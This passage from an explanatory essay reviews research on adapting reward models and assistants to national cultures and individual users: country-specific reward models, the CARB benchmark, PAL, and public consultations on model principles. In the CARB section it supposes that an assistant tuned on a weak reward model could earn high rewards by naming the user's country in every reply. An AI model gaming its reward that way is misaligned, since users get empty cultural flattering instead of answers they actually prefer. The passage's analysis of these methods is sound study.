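| −3 | 5% | Yes | 0.07 |

The choices with the most influence are therefore those that the general model already predicted, but not confidently.

The researchers tested each country's reward model on choices by people it had not learned from. These are the percentages it predicted correctly when the general model was a small one from the OpenAssistant project:

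| Country | General model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Tuned method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.54 | 60.03 | 59.89 |
| South Africa | 64.06 | 61.80 | 64.17 |
| New Zealand | 56.55 | 62.58 | 62.30 |
| Australia | 59.61 | 59.93 | 60.26 |
| Mexico | 51.64 | 60.93 | 63.39 |
| Israel | 63.03 | 65.96 | 67.84 |
| Canada | 60.40 | 63.58 | 66.09 |
| Average | 58.55 | 62.12 | 63.42 |

Ordinary fine-tuning, which uses all of a country's choices, produced nearly three quarters of the improvement. Filtering and weighting added 1.3 points on average. When the researchers instead discarded the same number of pairs at random, the average was only 60.26, so which pairs they keep matters.

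Even so, 1.3 points is a small gain, and the tests were small. The Mexican percentages are all consistent with a test set of 122 pairs, in which case the method's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning in Mexico would be three pairs. The researchers repeated each experiment three times with the training data in a different order, but they kept the same people in the test. They describe no data separate from the training and test sets for choosing the settings, so they may have picked the cut-off and β that did best on the test. With their original settings, the average was 62.72.

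The choice of general model mattered about as much. Oh and colleagues repeated the experiment with the larger Tülu 3 reward model, which averaged 62.55 before any training on the countries' choices, slightly better than the OpenAssistant model after ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Tülu 3 on each country's choices raised its average only to 62.86, weighting alone raised it to 63.01, and combining filtering with weighting lowered it to 61.79 at best. A company might therefore gain as much by using a better general model as by collecting a few hundred choices in each country.

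The method did much better on a different test. Oh and colleagues had the reward models score the possible answers to international opinion-poll questions, then compared the scores with the answers people in each country had given. Average similarity rose from 83.0 to 89.7, where 100 is a perfect match. But the average covers only four countries, chosen partly because the method had done well on their ratings. The researchers also give no figure for ordinary fine-tuning, so the gain may come simply from training on local choices. They did not tune an assistant with any of the reward models.

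The researchers estimate that discarding pairs makes training up to 2.8 times as data-efficient. This saves computing time but not raters' wages, because a company must collect the choices before it can discard any.

### Is strong disagreement noise?

Oh and colleagues give less weight to choices that strongly disagree with the general model because they suspect that many are mistakes. A country's choices reflect both real preferences and errors such as careless clicks. If people's real preferences rarely differ much from the general model's predictions, then the lower the probability the model assigns to a choice, the more likely that choice is an error.

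Some of their examples support this. One of the most divergent responses in the data answers a question about slices of cheesecake and then switches to computer code. But the same list includes a reply that calls the National party a party for "white middle aged men and women". The researchers class this as an unwarranted opinion, but a rater who liked the reply may have sincerely preferred it.

The general model can also be wrong. A Canadian asked how to start learning Japanese and whether it was too late at an advanced age. The rater preferred a reply that said many people find Japanese easier to learn than some other languages. The general model's reward was 6.25 higher for a reply in which the AI claimed to be 58 and fascinated by Japan, so with β at 1 the rater's sensible choice would get a weight of 0.002.

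Weighting can reverse a country's majority. Suppose the general model favours the proud draft by 0.5, and 55 per cent of a country's raters choose the modest one. At the tuned settings, the filter keeps both kinds of choice, but each choice of the modest draft counts for only 0.63. The weighted data then favour the proud draft by 56 to 44. More than 61 per cent of raters would have to choose the modest draft for the weighted data to favour it.

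When the general model has a stronger preference, the filter causes the opposite problem. If the model favours the proud draft by 2, the filter discards every choice of that draft as too predictable. Only choices of the modest draft remain, whether 80 or 20 per cent of the country made them. The number of these choices still differs, but the remaining data doesn't show how many people chose the proud draft. The low weights partly make up for this, but how well the two errors cancel depends on the settings rather than on what people in the country like.

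The researchers' results suggest that the method learns little about what sets a country apart. On test choices that contradicted the general model, which that model by definition gets wrong, ordinary fine-tuning was right 27.4 per cent of the time, the tuned method 28.7 per cent, and weighting without filtering only 18.2 per cent. Filtering without weighting got 63.0 per cent of these right, but its accuracy on all choices was 46.9 per cent, worse than guessing, because it had learned mainly to contradict the general model. By a rough calculation, more than half of the tuned method's overall 1.3-point gain came from choices on which the country and the general model agreed.

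Oh and colleagues consider this a reasonable compromise. They don't want a country's model to become extreme, and they warn that a high score on the contradicting choices may be a sign of bias. They may be right if a company wants steady predictions. But if it wants to find out whether Chileans prefer modest drafts, giving less weight to strong disagreement risks removing the evidence it needs. The best setting may also differ between countries, since New Zealand's results improved when the researchers set β to 4, which leaves most disagreements nearly intact.

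Checking a rater's choice against the choices of others from the same country would be a better test for noise than checking it against a general model. A careless click is unlikely to recur when ten other New Zealanders judge the same pair of responses, but a real difference in taste should. Community Alignment would allow this check for many prompts, but PRISM rarely does.

### Can a reward model recognise a culture?

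A reward model trained for Japan might learn to reward answers that mention Japan instead of answers that Japanese people like. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built a benchmark, CARB, that can reveal such shortcuts. It covers ten cultures, each represented by a language, and four subjects: everyday knowledge, values, safety and language use such as idioms. In each of its 8,576 items, the reward model must pick the one appropriate answer out of four.

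The best reward model, a large Qwen model, averaged 76.5 per cent. All the models did well on safety and did worst on values, where results also varied most between cultures. Seven of the top ten were ordinary language models that judged answers in words, rather than reward models that return only a number.

The researchers then altered answers about Arab, Chinese and Spanish culture to see what changed the scores. One alteration changed the cultural content but kept the label, as if an answer about gifts in Japan still said "in Japan" but described the wrong custom. This should change the score a lot. The other alterations removed the label, translated the answer or rephrased it, and should hardly affect the score. The best reward models followed this pattern, but the weaker models' scores depended more on labels, language and wording than on content. An assistant tuned with one of the weaker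 models could earn high rewards by naming the user's country in every reply.

To reduce this reliance on surface cues, Hongbin Zhang and colleagues developed a method called Think-as-Locals. A language model writes down the criteria by which people in the culture would judge two answers, then chooses an answer. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for choosing correctly and for writing criteria that make the correct choice more likely than it would be without them.

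The researchers claim an average gain of over 10 per cent. A seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB rose from 62.6 to 78.8. But a rival method retrained on the same data reached 75.5, so the training data probably account for most of the improvement. In a further test, the model trained with the new method did respond less to surface cues than the model it started from.

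CARB provides little information about raters' tastes, however. Language models wrote the appropriate answers from reference material about the right culture, and the inappropriate ones from material about the wrong culture. Human annotators checked a sample, but local people did not choose the preferred answers. The benchmark can test a reward model's knowledge of Japanese customs, but not whether the model would pick the draft a Japanese manager prefers. In Think-as-Locals, a language model also generates the criteria, and its portrayal of local people may be a stereotype. But engineers can read these criteria and show them to a local person.

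### Learning one person's taste

Since most of the disagreement in the surveys was between people in the same country, a company could adapt to individual users rather than to countries. Oh and colleagues describe two such methods. PAL treats each user as a mixture of a few typical sets of preferences, and VPL compresses a user's preferences into a short list of numbers that the reward model uses.

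Suppose PAL has learned two typical sets of preferences, one that favours the proud draft by a reward gap of 2 and one that favours the modest draft by the same amount. A user whose preferences are 30 per cent the first set and 70 per cent the second has a reward gap of 0.8 in favour of the modest draft, and should choose it 69 per cent of the time. PAL needs only the user's percentages, which it can estimate from a few choices. For example, if half of all users choose the modest draft 70 per cent of the time and the rest choose it 30 per cent of the time, five choices are enough to place a user in the correct half 84 per cent of the time.

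A new user has made no choices, so she gets a default based on other people's ratings. Adapting a model to each user also requires the company to store a profile of that user's taste. According to Oh and colleagues, researchers have mostly tested these methods on artificial preferences or on preferences between pictures, so it isn't clear how well they work for choices between written answers.

On this evidence, balancing the pool is the sensible first step because it is simple and gave the smaller group most of the available benefit in the one experiment that allows a comparison. Individual adaptation fits the survey results better than national reward models do, but it still needs a fair default, which local ratings could supply.

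### Asking the public for principles

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares public opinion with the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each ranked four answers per prompt for 5 to 20 prompts and explained their rankings. OpenAI had written three of the four answers to represent different opinions. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

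People agreed with the reasoning model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI adopted some of these and postponed or rejected others.

OpenAI acknowledges several limits of this exercise. Participants had to read English, judged each behaviour without weighing it against others, and did not get to approve the final proposals. The model that applied the Spec had learned from human preference data, which may have brought its rankings closer to people's. An average of 80 per cent could also hide much lower agreement in a country with few participants. OpenAI also acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone on some culturally divisive questions.

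The consultation also collected people's reasons in a form others can inspect. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants rated possible criteria for an answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. The full data set has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another wanted relevant Islamic context.

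For a second version, the researchers kept up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt. The Senegal list kept a request to mention gender equality but dropped the Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues say that this shorter version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives", as one would expect when criteria are chosen for their high average ratings. In a follow-up test, people preferred the answer that better satisfied the criteria slightly more than 60 per cent of the time.

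Written criteria can be inspected, unlike the weights inside a reward model. Anyone can read a criterion such as "share the credit" and ask people in Osaka or Islamabad whether they agree with it. But someone still has to decide what to do when people in the two cities disagree.

In an earlier experiment, Anthropic trained two small models to compare them, one on principles drawn from the public and the other on its own list. The public's statements included one that the AI should put the common good above individual rights and another that was nearly the opposite. These resemble the interdependent and independent views of the self, so the two views can conflict within a single consultation.

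### What developers say they do

The large companies' recent documents describe the same rules for everyone, some consultation about those rules and, at OpenAI, limited local versions. Neither describes hiring raters by region to train separate reward models.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum and teaching methods, but doesn't mention ratings from Estonians. Under OpenAI's policy, localisation may change the language or tone of an answer, but not the substance or balance of facts, and it may not override rules against severe harm. How proud or modest a self-appraisal sounds would presumably count as tone, so the policy would allow it to vary by culture.

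Anthropic uses a single constitution, its name for its written principles, for its general-access Claude models, with exceptions only for some specialised models. In May 2026, it described conversations with religious, philosophical and cultural communities, and said it hoped these might inform the constitution and Claude's training. This hope does not commit Anthropic to a procedure or give any community a fixed share of influence.

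National projects can routinely recruit raters locally. In the PLLuM project, Polish speakers controlled the ratings, but they were consortium members and screened contractors rather than a cross-section of Poland's population.

### Objections to tuning for populations

Tuning by country treats people of the same nationality as if they shared the same preferences. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that national averages can hide minorities within a country and encourage stereotypes. All their data were in English, so their Chilean and Mexican models reflect the preferences of people who could chat with an AI in a second language. A national model can also override the preferences of a minority who might have been happier with the foreign default.

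A single worldwide model would not necessarily be fairer than country-specific ones, because some people's preferences would still be in the minority, possibly including those of whole countries. Using a country's ratings is easier to defend when they only set a default that users can change. Grouping people by their choices, as in MaxMin-RLHF, avoids national labels, but there may be no one who can say who belongs to each group or speak for its members.

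A more serious worry is that a local majority may prefer harmful answers, such as ones that demean a minority or give false medical advice. OpenAI's response is to set limits first and allow localisation only within them. This works for clear cases, but it gives the company that sets the limits the final decision on which local values are acceptable. MaxMin-RLHF needs such limits even more than majority rule does. If 2 per cent of raters are satisfied only by insults, the method will treat them as the worst-served group and optimise the model for their preferences.

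Local tuning may not serve the local majority either. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* describes a planned version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates, adapted to the local dialect, culture and law. It cites a Semafor report in which an unnamed person involved says one aim is to project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. That account is second-hand, but whenever a government is the customer, "local values" can mean the government's values. Ratings from a broad sample of residents would at least be evidence of what residents want, provided they felt free to answer honestly.

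Ratings record what people choose, which may not be what they would endorse after some thought. *New paper on aligning AI with human values* argues that systems that infer what people want from their behaviour can miss their real values, and that developers should state explicitly what people care about so others can check it. *OpenAI x DFT* reports a trial of this approach with 500 Americans. On topics such as how a chatbot should respond to someone asking for advice about abortion, the process looked for the moral intuitions that participants considered wisest, rather than counting choices.

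Reflection probably corrects some hasty choices. But people asked for their considered values may give the answer that sounds best, as they do on personality questionnaires. What counts as wise may also depend on culture. A person with an independent view of the self may think it wise to follow her own convictions, while someone with an interdependent view may think it wise to put her family's needs first.

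### Which self should a system serve?

Suppose the hospital administrator always plays down her work. She would send answer B, which shares the credit and admits the late training, because it sounds like her, but she wishes she were someone who would send answer A. If raters like her choose what they would send, the assistant will learn to write B and make it easier for her to stay as she is. Having them choose what their ideal selves would send will teach it to write A, but it will then also push confidence on users who never wanted it.

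This conflict is probably more common in some countries than in others. Most of the Canadian students in Vaughan-Johnston's first study wanted to like themselves more, while the Pakistani students were already close to their ideal on average. Switching from actual to ideal selves might therefore change an assistant for Canadians considerably and one for Pakistanis very little. Heine's Japanese students were far from their ideals, but self-confidence was the trait they wanted least, so they might choose B as both their actual and ideal selves.

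There is a practical reason to favor the actual self in this case, because the administrator has to sign the document and her manager knows how she talks. The case for the ideal self is stronger when she regrets a habit, for instance if she learned to be modest because colleagues punished her for speaking up. But it is hard to tell an ideal from a duty. Her wish to be bolder may really be her employer's, which in Higgins's terms would make it part of her ought self.

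The user's ideal self should count for more than the raters'. A rater's ideal is some evidence of what other people from her culture want, but it gives her no authority over who a stranger becomes. If the administrator says what she wants, the assistant should write that. If she doesn't, it could write the draft that local raters would send and also offer a bolder one, so she can choose.

A company could find out how often the problem arises by asking raters which draft in each pair they would send and which they would like to be the kind of person to send. If the two answers nearly always matched, the company could train on either.
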